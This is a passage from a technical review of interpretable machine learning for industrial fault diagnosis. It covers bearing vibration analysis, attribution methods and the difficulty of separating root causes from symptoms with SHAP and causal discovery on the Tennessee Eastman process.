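The shaft speed also has to be right. Case Western Reserve University's *Normal Baseline Data* gives about 1,772 revolutions per minute for the load in that experiment, not 1,800. At 1,772, the two frequencies are 105.9 and 159.9 Hz. Assuming 1,800 makes the outer-ring frequency only 1.7 Hz too high, but its tenth harmonic is 17 Hz too high.

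Balls also slip slightly, which the formulas don't account for. *Application of Deep Learning for Predictive Maintenance of Oilfield Equipment* (2023) gives the calculated CWRU frequencies as 3.5848 and 5.4152 times the shaft speed. *Fault Diagnosis of Rolling Element Bearings with a Spectrum Searching Method* (2015) found peaks in the recordings at about 3.6 and 5.4 times the shaft speed.

### Envelope analysis

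Each impact makes the housing and nearby parts ring at a high frequency, and a vibration sensor mostly picks up this ringing. A simple version of the signal is a tone at frequency f_c whose strength rises and falls f_m times a second:

x(t) = [1 + m cos(2πf_m t)] × cos(2πf_c t)

Multiplying this out gives three tones, at f_c, f_c − f_m and f_c + f_m. If the parts ring at 3,000 Hz and the balls strike the pit 107.55 times a second, the spectrum has peaks at about 2,892, 3,000 and 3,108 Hz, but none at 107.55 Hz. The expression in square brackets is the envelope, the outline of the ringing, and its spectrum has a peak at 107.55 Hz.

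Envelope analysis recovers that outline from a recording. *Physics-Informed Multimodal Bearing Fault Classification under Variable Operating Conditions using Transfer Learning* (2025) describes the usual steps:

1. Filter the signal to keep a band around the ringing and remove noise and slow trends.
2. Apply the Hilbert transform, which shifts every frequency in the signal by a quarter of a cycle. Squaring the original and shifted signals, adding them and taking the square root gives the envelope.
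3. Compute the spectrum of the envelope and look for peaks at the calculated fault frequencies and their multiples.

Envelope analysis and related processing can reveal bearing faults that are hard to see in the raw spectrum. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) includes a CWRU recording with an outer-ring frequency of 107.3 Hz. Only 0.2% of the signal's energy lies below 500 Hz, yet the envelope spectrum has a peak near 107.3 Hz that is 23.5 times as strong as the background. *A Fault Diagnosis Method of Bogie Axle Box Bearing* describes an inner-ring fault that was not directly visible in the raw CWRU signal or its spectrum. After a related form of processing, a clear peak appeared at 157.5 Hz, close to the calculated 157.9 Hz. Even large recent models still use envelope features, such as the one in *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery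 Fault Diagnosis* (2026).

A matching peak is strong evidence but not proof. The spectrum-searching study found that recordings of damaged balls also had significant peaks at the outer-ring and inner-ring frequencies, so a technician could suspect the wrong part. In the simulations of *Condition Monitoring of Ball Bearings Based on Machine Learning*, even an undamaged bearing produced a small peak at the outer-ring frequency, because each ball slightly lifted the ring as it passed through the most heavily loaded zone.

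### Moving an explanation from moments to frequencies

When a network reads raw vibration, it is practically impossible for an engineer to identify the faulty bearing ring from a heatmap that scores how much each reading matters to the network. For an outer-ring fault in the bearing type that Paderborn University tested, a quarter-second recording at 1,500 revolutions per minute contains 16,000 readings and 19 impacts. The engineer would have to notice, despite noise and the rapid ringing, that the marks on the heatmap recur every 13.1 milliseconds rather than every 8.1, the interval for an inner-ring fault.

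Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, found a way to get scores for envelope frequencies from such a network without retraining it. It relies on the fact that any vibration signal can be written as

x(t) = a(t) × cos θ(t)

where a(t) is the envelope and θ(t) is the phase, which tracks the rapid oscillation underneath. The method computes the envelope spectrum Z and the phase from the recording, and then keeps the phase fixed. It adds a step in front of the network that rebuilds the signal from Z:

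new model(Z) = network( F⁻¹(Z) × cos θ )

F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns the spectrum back into an envelope. If Z is unchanged, the network receives the original recording and makes the same prediction. Any standard attribution method can score the components of Z, because the extra step is equivalent to one more linear layer.

The scores have two weaknesses. Attribution methods change parts of Z separately, so the rebuilt envelope can be negative at some moments, which a real envelope never is. The phase also stays fixed, so the scores cannot show whether the network relied on the frequency of the ringing.

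### Two measures of agreement with engineers

Decker and colleagues then measured how far a network's reasons matched those of an engineer looking for an outer-ring fault. They counted the outer-ring frequency and ten of its multiples as informative, with a tolerance of 2% for slip. The first measure is the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls on informative frequencies. The second compares squared attributions, in decibels:

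10 × log₁₀( sum of squares at informative frequencies / sum of squares elsewhere )

Suppose the attribution is 3 at the outer-ring frequency, 1 at twice that frequency, and 0.4 at each of ten unrelated frequencies. The informative share is 4 out of 8, or 50%. The second measure uses the squared scores, so it is 10 × log₁₀(10 / 1.6), or about 8 decibels. It is positive because squaring gives less weight to the many small scores, which may be noise.

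A low share of attribution in the informative bands can still be far better than chance. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, these bands cover about 200 Hz of a spectrum that extends to 32,000 Hz, so if attribution were spread evenly over all frequencies, less than 1% would fall within them.

The team trained three networks on Paderborn recordings of healthy bearings and of bearings with artificial outer-ring damage, all at 1,500 revolutions per minute. They tested the networks on real damage from accelerated wear tests, first at the same speed and then at 900 revolutions per minute. They also built a simple envelope rule, which reports a fault if enough of the envelope's energy lies at the outer-ring frequency and its multiples. Recall is the share of faults detected, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct:

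| Model, from most to least aligned | Recall, real faults | Recall, unseen speed | Precision, unseen speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network | 95.6% | 58.1% | 99.4% |
| LSTM | 81.4% | 52.4% | 99.6% |
| Fully connected network | 63.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Envelope rule | 75.1% | 84.4% | 65.7% |

Ranking the networks by alignment, measured on faults that the envelope rule could detect, gave the same order as ranking them by recall on real faults. This suggests that engineers could use alignment to compare networks before they have recordings of real damage. But there are only six ways to order three networks, so a measure with no predictive value would produce the right order one time in six.

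At the unseen speed, all three networks detected far fewer faults than the envelope rule. One plausible reason is that the outer-ring frequency falls from 76.3 to 45.8 Hz, a change that the rule accounts for but that was absent from the networks' training data. The comparison favours the rule, though, because the researchers used the correct labels to choose its threshold separately for each data set. The rule also raised alarms on roughly 36% of the healthy signals at that speed, against less than 1% for the convolutional network. The convolutional network and the LSTM had such high precision that they might have found more faults at a lower alarm threshold. That precision may be overstated, however, because Paderborn University's *Data Sets and Download* lists only six undamaged bearings, so the healthy test signals probably came from bearings also used in training.

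### Separating the ringing from the impacts

The structure that rings doesn't by itself identify the fault, because two faults can make the same structure ring and one fault can make several ring. A map of envelope frequencies shows only how often the impacts occur, while a map of ordinary frequencies shows mainly what is ringing. *CS-SHAP* puts envelope and ordinary frequencies on separate axes.

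The method starts from a spectrogram. For each frequency, it then uses a second Fourier transform to measure how often the energy rises and falls:

CS(f, α) = Fourier transform over time of |STFT(f, t)|²

The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) produces the spectrogram. The frequency f identifies the ringing, and α is the rate of the impacts here, not the contact angle. A steady tone appears at α = 0 because its energy does not rise and fall. The method keeps the phases so that it can rebuild the signal, and it adds this rebuilding step before the network. It then computes Shapley values for the cells of the map.

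Chen, Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated signals, for which they knew what distinguished the classes:

| Component | Ringing frequency | Impacts per second | Present in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | 1,500 Hz | 50 | All classes |
| Healthy | Random, 1,000–4,000 Hz | Random, 20–200 | Healthy only |
| Fault 1 | 2,500 Hz | 100 | Fault 1 only |
| Fault 2 | 3,500 Hz | 125 | Fault 2 only |

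The trained network classified 99.98% of the test signals correctly. For a healthy signal, *CS-SHAP* attributed the classification mostly to the absence of the two fault components and not at all to the shared component. This is correct if the network learned what the researchers built into the data. But the two faults differ in both ringing frequency and impact rate, so either axis alone can tell them apart. The one-dimensional versions of SHAP also gave broadly correct, though less complete, explanations. The simulation therefore supports computing attributions on frequencies but does not test the main advantage of using two axes.

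Real recordings support that advantage. In the CWRU data, an inner-ring fault and a ball fault both produced ringing between about 3,300 and 3,500 Hz. The version that used ordinary frequencies gave this region both positive and negative scores for the same class, while *CS-SHAP* separated the two faults by their impact rates. For an outer-ring fault, the envelope version correctly highlighted the outer-ring frequency but could not show whether the ringing at 2,870 Hz or 3,400 Hz mattered more. *CS-SHAP* gave more credit to the ringing at 3,400 Hz.

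The error for a cracked gear tooth was more serious. The ordinary-frequency version of the map assigned almost no importance to ringing at 1,100 and 2,100 Hz, although both frequencies were strong in the recording and 2,100 Hz was important in two other versions. An engineer who relied on that map would have missed the evidence for the crack.

These comparisons have no known correct answer. The researchers decided which components characterized each fault by inspecting the recordings, so agreement with their list tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. They acknowledge that this kind of validation often relies on human judgement.

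### Asking whether the network recognizes a fault rate

The explanations so far concern one recording at a time. Concept explanations address a more general question, such as whether a network's outer-ring alarms respond to ringing that repeats at the outer-ring frequency. Decker and colleagues studied this in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, using a method called TCAV:

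1. Simulate 200 signals in which the ringing repeats at the outer-ring frequency and 200 in which it repeats at random rates.
2. Run them all through the network and record the values in its second-to-last layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups. Its direction represents the concept inside the network.
4. For each real outer-ring recording, calculate whether a small move in that direction would raise the network's outer-ring score.

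The TCAV score is the share of recordings whose class score would rise if the model's internal activations shifted slightly toward the concept. If the class score rises for 80 of 100 recordings, the TCAV score is 80%. It reflects only the direction of each effect, so 80 tiny increases give the same result as 80 large ones.

The method works only if the linear classifier can separate the two groups. It did so consistently for only two of the five network designs, DenseNet and ResNet. The other three did at least as well on the diagnostic task, so they may encode the fault rate in a form that a linear classifier cannot separate, or they may use other evidence.

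The method did point to a possible weakness in the DenseNet trained on real Paderborn damage. The network's TCAV score was about 80% for outer-ring faults but much lower for inner-ring faults. The network also identified 89% of the outer-ring recordings correctly, but only 60% of the inner-ring ones. An engineer might respond by collecting more inner-ring recordings. With artificial Paderborn damage, most TCAV scores for both networks were around 50% or lower, so the networks mainly used something other than the calculated fault rates.

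### Giving the network the engineer's view

Another option is to train the network on the envelope spectrum. Lu, Bray and colleagues (2023) did this in *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis*, and also divided each frequency by the shaft speed. The outer-ring frequency of the Paderborn bearing then stays at 3.05 whether the shaft turns at 900 or 1,500 revolutions per minute, which removes one obstacle to using a model at a new speed.

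Grad-CAM maps of the vibration spectra were compared with the calculated fault frequencies. One outer-ring recording had clear peaks at 3.05, 6.10 and 9.15, which are the outer-ring frequency and its next two multiples. For an inner-ring recording, Grad-CAM gave high importance to the region around 4.9, the inner-ring frequency. The inner-ring spectrum was harder to read because its peaks were weaker and there were others away from the fault frequencies. This is common with inner-ring faults because a pit on the inner ring moves in and out of the loaded part of the bearing as the shaft turns.

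The software also retrieved the training recordings with the most similar maps. For the inner-ring recording, it retrieved cases with little importance near 4.9 when it compared whole maps, but cases with high importance there when it compared only narrow bands around the fault frequencies. The latter cases look more convincing, but this is partly because the software had searched for that similarity.

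Lu and colleagues checked whether the retrieved recordings mattered by removing the 40% of training recordings with the most similar maps and retraining. Accuracy fell from 98.4% to 93.4% with whole maps and 92.8% with narrow bands, while removing random recordings had no such effect. However, the study had only two bearings per condition, and pieces of the same recordings appeared in both training and test data, so a "similar case" could be another moment from the same test on the same bearing.

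Other models include the fault frequencies in their calculations. Muñoz Guitiérrez and Wotawa (2025), in *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis*, designed filters that respond to energy at a fault frequency and subtract energy in the surrounding band, so a peak counts only if it stands out. They used the filter outputs to track the condition of bearings run to failure and to predict their remaining life. The 2025 physics-informed model combines fault-frequency features with features that a network learns from the raw signal. An engineer can check the fault-frequency features, but the network may still base its decision on the learned ones.

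All these approaches need the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions, a limitation that Vieira and colleagues note for models built on fault frequencies. If the maintenance log does not record which replacement bearing was fitted, the calculated frequency can be wrong.

### A diagnosis with a frequency to check

With a heatmap, the engineer still has to judge whether the highlighted area is close enough to a fault frequency. In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to output a frequency along with its diagnosis. If the network outputs an outer-ring fault and 74.63 Hz, the software compares this frequency with the 76.32 Hz calculated for that fault and reports a gap of 1.69 Hz.

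During training, the correct frequency was the one calculated for the labelled fault, or the shaft speed for a healthy bearing. To discourage the network from memorizing one frequency per fault, the researchers stretched or compressed some recordings in time and adjusted the correct frequency to match. Adding the frequency output did not measurably reduce diagnostic accuracy.

On the Paderborn data, wrong diagnoses were much more common when the gap was large:

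| Gap between predicted and calculated frequency | Fault diagnoses | Wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–5 Hz | 14,315 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 5–10 Hz | 1,720 | 9 | 0.52% |
| 10–20 Hz | 658 | 11 | 1.67% |
| More than 20 Hz | 1,339 | 205 | 15.31% |

An expert who reviewed every fault diagnosis with a gap above 10 Hz would check 11% of them and catch 216 of the 230 errors. The network's ordinary confidence score separated right from wrong diagnoses slightly better on these data, and clearly better on a second data set with several shaft speeds. The gap is still useful as an additional check. Among diagnoses with more than 99% confidence, those with a gap above 10 Hz were wrong about 18 times as often as the others, although each group had only seven errors.

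Each Paderborn input lasts 16 milliseconds, barely longer than the 13.1 milliseconds between two impacts on the outer ring, so the predicted frequency is not a measurement of the impacts. The researchers presume that the network infers the frequency from the shape of the vibration, which also helps it identify the fault. A small gap may therefore show only that two outputs of the same network agree. However, on the data with several speeds, the average error was 6.1 Hz, compared with 9.4 Hz for the best fixed guess per fault type, so the network used some information beyond the type of fault.

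The check also cannot find missed faults. The network classified 182 damaged Paderborn samples as healthy, and its frequency output for such samples tended towards the shaft speed, as if the bearing were healthy. All the damage was artificial, and the researchers appear to have split half-overlapping pieces of the same recordings between training and testing, so error rates on a working pump could be much higher.

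When a longer recording is available, a better check is to compute an ordinary envelope spectrum from it. Chen, Liu and colleagues note that four seconds of data can separate frequencies 0.25 Hz apart. The spectrum does not depend on the network, so it can expose an error that both of the network's outputs share.

### Faults without the classic symptoms

Some damaged bearings have no clear peak at a fault frequency. The envelope rule of Decker and colleagues missed about 25% of the real faults at the training speed, while the convolutional network missed 4%. At least 20% of the faults were therefore ones that the network detected and the rule did not. Detecting such faults is one of the main reasons to use deep learning.

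Explanations help least with the faults that the rule could not detect. When the researchers examined training recordings of these faults, much less of the attribution fell on the informative frequencies for all three networks. The networks were using other evidence, which could be a real sign of damage that envelope analysis overlooks, such as a change in how the housing rings, or a shortcut, such as a peculiarity of one test bearing. The attribution map looks unfamiliar to an engineer in both cases, so the model may correctly identify a fault for a reason that nobody can check.

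Rejecting every alarm that lacks a calculated fault frequency would discard many of the extra faults the network finds. But confidence in these alarms has to come from how well the model has performed on bearings it was not trained on, because they have no separate support from physics. The software should tell the technician that it found no calculated fault frequency. Unless the machine is at immediate risk, it is sensible to take a longer recording, move the sensor closer to the suspect bearing and repeat the measurement after a few days, before anyone opens the machine.

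### A damaged part is not a root cause

Even a perfect match identifies only the damaged part. The outer-ring frequency is the same whether the pit came from a misaligned shaft, dirty lubricant or stray current.

The training data may not help to separate these causes. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Bearing Data Center*, researchers made the CWRU faults by electro-discharge machining, which removes metal with sparks. All the damage in the collection therefore has the same cause, and a model trained on it has no examples for learning to distinguish damage caused by a misaligned shaft from damage caused by dirty grease.

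## Separating root causes from symptoms

Researchers can test whether an explanation reaches the root cause only if their data contain faults with different causes and they know what caused each one. The Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993, provides such data. It has a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a separator and a stripper, which removes unreacted material from the product. Users switch on one of 20 preset disturbances, most of which have a documented cause, and record how the plant's 41 measurements and 12 control signals respond.

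### The same variables for different repairs

Gravanis and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize the disturbances and explained its decisions with Integrated Gradients and SHAP. They averaged the scores over the first 100 samples after each disturbance began. In disturbance 11, the temperature of the cooling water entering the reactor varies. The LSTM recognized this fault with 99% accuracy, and both methods ranked the same three variables highest:

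| Variable | Integrated Gradients | SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor temperature | 4.34 | 5.74 |
| Cooling-valve signal | 5.01 | 4.00 |
| Cooling-water outlet temperature | 2.11 | 0.65 |
| Highest score of any other variable | 0.23 | 0.39 |

These scores average zero over the 53 variables, with a standard deviation of about one, so a negative score means only that a variable mattered less than average. SHAP gives the outlet temperature a score only slightly higher than those of the remaining variables, so the SHAP explanation depends mainly on the other two.

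Disturbance 4 is a sudden, lasting change in the same inlet temperature, and disturbance 14 is a sticking cooling-water valve. Gravanis and colleagues list all three disturbances among the faults that directly affect the reactor, and report that their heatmap highlights the same three variables for reactor faults. The heatmap shows that these faults share their important variables, but readers can't tell how closely the scores match because the paper gives numerical scores only for disturbances 8 and 11.

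Even partial overlap between the explanations for two faults makes it harder for a technician to choose the right repair. If the inlet water is too warm, the repair is somewhere in the cooling-water supply, but a sticking valve has to be freed or replaced. An explanation that lists the reactor temperature and the cooling valve fits both faults.

The paper also describes disturbance 11 inconsistently, as a step in its text and as random variation in its tables. A step in the inlet temperature would be disturbance 4. The two disturbances have their cause in the same place and differ only in their pattern over time, and averaging the scores over 100 samples removes most of that pattern.

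Some other explanations came closer to the cause. When the plant lost feed A, the methods highlighted the valve that controls feed A, and when feed C's supply pressure fell, they highlighted the valve for that stream. A technician would go to the right pipe, but replacing the valve would not restore the supply.

### Why symptoms get the credit

Attribution can only divide credit among the model's inputs, and the cause may not be one of them. The simulated plant measures the reactor's cooling water temperature at the outlet but not at the inlet, where disturbances 4 and 11 begin, so any attribution method can only credit a symptom of these two disturbances.

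Automatic control then affects which symptoms are visible. When warmer water heats the reactor, the controller opens the cooling valve until the temperature returns to its target. The deviation disappears from the temperature and reappears in the valve signal. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a simple control loop to measure this effect:

rate of change of controller output = k × (target − controlled variable)

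controlled variable = controller output + disturbance

With k = 100 and a slowly varying disturbance, the controlled variable had a correlation of 0.043 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the controller's output. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, although the disturbance and the output both directly affect the controlled variable. The correlation between the disturbance and the output was −0.999, even though the disturbance affects the output only through the controlled variable.

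If the reactor worked like this, the valve signal would track the inlet temperature almost perfectly, and the reactor temperature would look irrelevant. A model trained on the data would rely on the valve signal, so a faithful explanation of the model would point to the valve even though it is healthy. Most real control is looser. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) describes how the slow part of a disturbance moves from the controlled variable to the valve as control tightens. The high scores for reactor temperature suggest that control in the simulated plant left some of the deviation visible in that temperature.

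One cause can also affect many measurements. In Ziletti's simulated plants, an unmeasured property such as the purity of a raw material can change several sensor readings at once, and measurements taken after the product has formed respond to a problem that began much earlier. All of these measurements can help a model predict a fault even though they don't cause it.

Disturbance 8, a variation in the composition of a feed, shows that explanation methods can give high scores to variables far from the root cause. SHAP gave its highest score, 5.04, to the compressor's power use, while Integrated Gradients gave 6.37 to the reactor's cooling-water outlet temperature. Gravanis and colleagues consider SHAP more informative here because its top variables deviated more from normal, and they expect deviations to be largest near the root cause. However, feedback control can produce the opposite pattern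 by holding the variables near the cause steady and moving the deviation elsewhere.

Training adds another obstacle, because a classifier only has to learn enough to tell its classes apart. One symptom may be enough to separate healthy running from disturbance 11. If the classes also include the sticking valve, the model must learn a feature that distinguishes the two faults, such as how quickly the valve signal swings. But a single score per variable cannot show this difference, because the patterns of both faults occur in the same signals.

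In the simulation, each label identifies the disturbance, so a correct classification already gives the cause and the attribution adds little. A real plant has such labels only for previously diagnosed faults. When a new cause produces familiar symptoms, the model assigns the closest existing label, and the explanation can still look reasonable. *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis in Automotive HiL Validation* (2026), a study of vehicle testing, likewise concludes that attribution-based methods "frequently confuse symptoms with causes".

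### Smearing in contribution plots

Process engineers faced a related problem long before deep learning, and they used contribution plots to address it. A contribution plot starts from a statistical model of how the variables normally move together. Each variable's contribution to the alarm is the squared difference between its reading and the model's estimate. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) describes the usual rule of assigning the fault to the variable with the largest contribution.

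The expected values are calculated from all the readings, including the faulty ones, so one bad sensor makes healthy sensors look abnormal. Engineers call this smearing. Suppose three temperature sensors normally agree, and the model expects each to equal their average:

| Errors in the three readings | Average | Contributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 0, 0 | 1 | 4, 1, 1 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 2 | 1, 1, 4 |

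When one sensor is faulty, it gets the largest contribution, although a third of the total goes to healthy sensors. When two are faulty, the healthy one gets the largest contribution. *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems* (2018) notes that contribution plots are popular because they are easy to use and need no prior knowledge, but may not identify the right variables when several sensors fail. *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) cites earlier work that found the plots work well only when engineers also have physical insight into the process.

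Smearing comes from the method's calculations, so a better method can reduce it, but no attribution method will remove the physical spread of heat, pressure or material through a plant. Both can affect an autoencoder's error map.

### A symptom called a root cause

In *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) take the variable with the highest average SHAP value as the root cause. They trained a convolutional network on ten of the Tennessee Eastman disturbances and checked the SHAP rankings for two of them. The stripper temperature ranked first for disturbance 10 and the reactor temperature for disturbance 11. Relying on earlier studies, they call these the "true root-cause features".

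Disturbance 10 is a random variation in the temperature of feed C. As Li and colleagues explain, this directly affects the stripper temperature, which is therefore a symptom. An operator could hold the stripper temperature steady by adjusting the steam supply, but the feed temperature would still vary.

The result is still useful if it is described more modestly. A random guess among the 22 variables would be right for both disturbances only once in 484 attempts, so SHAP clearly did better than chance. For disturbance 10, it found a sensor close to the cause, so a technician would know to start with the stripper and the streams that enter it. The test was easier than it looks, though, because the 22 variables were all measurements. SHAP could not select the cooling-valve signal, which ranked first or second for disturbance 11 in the study by Gravanis and colleagues, because the network never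 received it.

### Observing and intervening

To get from a symptom to its cause, an engineer needs to know what affects what. A causal graph records this by drawing an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. It also makes it possible to distinguish between observing a value and setting it, which statisticians write as

P(alarm | valve = 60%) and P(alarm | do(valve = 60%))

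An alarm may be likely when the cooling valve happens to be 60% open, because the controller opens the valve that far only when something is heating the reactor. If an operator sets the valve to 60%, an alarm may be unlikely, because the extra cooling water lowers the temperature. A model trained on ordinary records learns the first probability, but the choice of a repair depends on the second.

A chain of three variables shows what this means for attribution. Suppose water cools the oil of a gearbox and the oil cools a bearing. Measured as deviations from normal,

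oil temperature = 0.8 × water temperature + the oil's own deviation

bearing temperature = 0.5 × oil temperature + the bearing's own deviation

One day the water is 10 degrees too warm and there is no other fault. This makes the oil 8 degrees too warm and the bearing 4 degrees too warm. The alarm model uses only the bearing temperature, so its score is 4. Ordinary Shapley values with a normal day as the baseline give all 4 points to the bearing and none to the oil or water.

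This describes the model correctly, but cooling the bearing would clear the alarm while leaving the oil and water too warm. Cooling the oil would return the oil and bearing to normal but not the water. Only correcting the water temperature would return all three to normal.

### Sharing the credit along a causal graph

Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, treat the absent inputs differently. The calculation treats setting an input to its actual value as an intervention and lets the effects flow along the arrows. In the gearbox, the score is 4 whether the water is set 10 degrees too warm, the oil 8 degrees too warm or the bearing 4 degrees too warm. The first variable in the order therefore gets all 4 points, and each variable comes first in a third of the orders.

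Another approach is to find where the deviation started. The oil's own deviation is 8 − 0.8 × 10 = 0, so the oil responded normally to the warm water. The bearing's own deviation is 4 − 0.5 × 8 = 0. Only the water has an unexplained deviation.

| Attribution | Water | Oil | Bearing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Credit for each variable's own deviation | 4 | 0 | 0 |

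The last row is the most useful for finding a root cause, but it is only as accurate as the two equations. It stops at the earliest measured variable, so it cannot show whether the water is warm because of a fouled heat exchanger or a failed fan in the cooling tower.

Researchers from Toshiba and two Japanese universities developed a version that learns the graph from data. Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*, explain unusually large prediction errors. This suits alarms that go off when, for example, a bearing is much hotter than a model predicts from its load and speed. The method has four steps:

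1. Estimate a causal graph that connects the inputs, the quantity to be predicted and the prediction error.
2. Fit an equation that predicts each variable from the variables with arrows into it. Whatever the equation leaves unexplained is that variable's own deviation.
3. Score how unusual the error is as −log of the probability of an error at least that large. An error that occurs once in 1,000 cases scores 6.9.
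4. Replace the variables' own deviations with randomly drawn ordinary ones, in different combinations, and use Shapley values to share out the resulting changes in the score.

In the main simulation, X1 and X3 affected X2, which affected the target. Yokoyama and colleagues added a disturbance of 20 to X1 and repeated the test 50 times. Their method identified X1 as the root cause. Five other methods, including LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients, almost never did, and most gave X2 the largest share of the attribution. They explain that X2 alone is enough to predict the target, just as the bearing temperature is in the gearbox example.

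The method was less reliable for small disturbances. When the researchers supplied a graph with errors in it, the method found the root cause in 66% of cases for a disturbance of 0.5 (the average size of the ordinary noise), 85% at 0.7 and 99% at 0.9. These rates hardly changed whether the graph contained one, two or three errors, which the researchers see as a sign that the method may be robust to mistakes in the graph. But every error was an extra arrow, and fitting the equations can largely remove the effect of an extra arrow by giving it a weight near zero. The researchers did not test missing or reversed arrows, which could do much more damage.

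They also applied the method to forecasts of the water flowing into the Taisetsu Dam in Japan. For the five largest errors, it attributed the largest share to water stored in the ground at two observation points upstream of the dam. This is plausible, but nobody knew the true cause, and ranking the variables by how far each was from its average put the same two points first. The method also assumes that no unmeasured variable affects several of the measured ones, which is true of few machines.

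### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer a graph from recordings. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by connecting every pair of variables. It then removes a connection if the two variables are unrelated after accounting for others. In the gearbox, water and bearing temperatures rise together, but once the oil temperature is known, the water temperature provides no further information about the bearing temperature. The algorithm therefore removes the connection between them.

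The method still cannot determine which way the remaining arrows point. A chain from water to oil to bearing, the reverse chain, and a graph in which the oil affects both the water and the bearing all predict the same pattern of correlations. The engineer has to use other knowledge to choose among them.

dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, describe the assumptions behind several common algorithms:

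| Algorithm | How it works | What it assumes or allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PC | Removes connections using independence tests | No unmeasured common causes; every causal link leaves a statistical trace |
| FCI | Extends PC | Allows unmeasured common causes, but leaves some relationships undecided |
| LiNGAM | Uses the shape of the noise to find the direction of arrows | Straight-line relationships and noise that does not follow a bell curve |
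| NOTEARS | Searches for the best-fitting graph by continuous optimization | A graph without loops |

Feedback control violates the assumption that causally linked variables are correlated. In Kennaway's loop, the only visible correlation is between the disturbance and the controller's output. An algorithm that relied on these correlations would link the disturbance directly to the output and omit the controlled variable, even though the disturbance affects the output only through that variable. Kennaway concludes that methods that need this assumption cannot be applied to such systems.

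Results on industrial data are weak for large plants. F1, the usual measure, balances the share of true arrows that an algorithm finds against the share of its arrows that are true, and 1 is perfect. KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), in *DMCD*, compared their method with published results for ten algorithms on the Tennessee Eastman plant. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) tested eight newer methods on three processes:

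| Process | Variables | Best F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tennessee Eastman, ten established algorithms | 33 | 0.18 |
| Tennessee Eastman, newer methods | 31 | 0.31 |
| Food factory | 17 | 0.51 |
| Distillation column | 8 | 0.85 |

PC scored 0.18. About a quarter of its arrows were correct, and it found roughly one in seven of the true ones. NOTEARS scored zero. KaPatel and colleagues had a language model draft a graph from the names and descriptions of the variables, then checked the draft against the data. This method averaged 0.21 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so its lead over PC is small.

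Ziletti tested eight methods on simulated batch plants and found that all performed worse as difficulties such as control loops and hidden causes were combined. Ziletti counts only variables that act directly on the target as correct and treats more distant causes as errors. This is reasonable for adjusting product quality, but a technician looking for a root cause often needs the distant cause. Results from such benchmarks therefore do not directly show how well a method would guide a repair.

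Some newer methods account for the limits of the data. *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) allows for unmeasured variables and calculates a range for an effect when the data do not determine a single value. Its tests covered simulated data, software services and power grid failures, but a range is also a sensible output for machines with few sensors.

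### Agreement between SHAP and a causal graph

dos Santos and colleagues combined the two kinds of analysis on the Tennessee Eastman plant. They used SHAP to choose 10 of 52 variables and retrained their models on those. The best one, a neural network, kept its accuracy of 87%, while the average of its accuracies on faulty and healthy samples rose from 65% to 71%. They then ran five discovery algorithms on the ten variables. They report that the graphs "align strikingly" with SHAP because variables from the cooling system and the stripper were prominent in both.

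This agreement is weak evidence because the graphs included only variables that SHAP had selected. If a graph method picked three variables at random from all 52, at least one would be among SHAP's top three 17% of the time. If it picked only from SHAP's top ten, that would rise to 71%. SHAP and the graphs also used data from the same plant, so a misleading correlation could affect both.

The five graphs differ on where faults begin. The root is the flow out of the bottom of the stripper in the PC graph and the reactor's cooling-water flow in the NOTEARS graph. In the LiNGAM graph, the stripper temperature has the strongest direct influence on faults. A technician would go to different equipment depending on the algorithm.

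The researchers could also have used the simulator to check their results, but they did not. Its users switch the disturbances on, so no temperature or flow in the plant can cause one. Arrows from cooling flow or stripper temperature to the fault therefore point the wrong way if an engineer reads them as causes. They may still show which variables help to detect a fault, but SHAP had already measured that.

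Engineers could make the comparison independent by drawing the graph from plant documents before looking at the SHAP results, or by learning it from all 52 variables on separate recordings. If the same variables stood out in that graph, the agreement would mean more. dos Santos and colleagues built a graph of all 52 variables, but used it to show how hard such a graph is to read.

### Following a wafer through the factory

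When products pass through a sequence of steps in a factory, the order is known in advance. Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025) used this order in *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis* to study defects on silicon wafers at the Albany NanoTech semiconductor plant in New York. Their data covered 572 wafers and 23,498 possible measurements, but 94% of the values were missing because the plant measures only a sample of wafers at each step. About half of the wafers had the defect.

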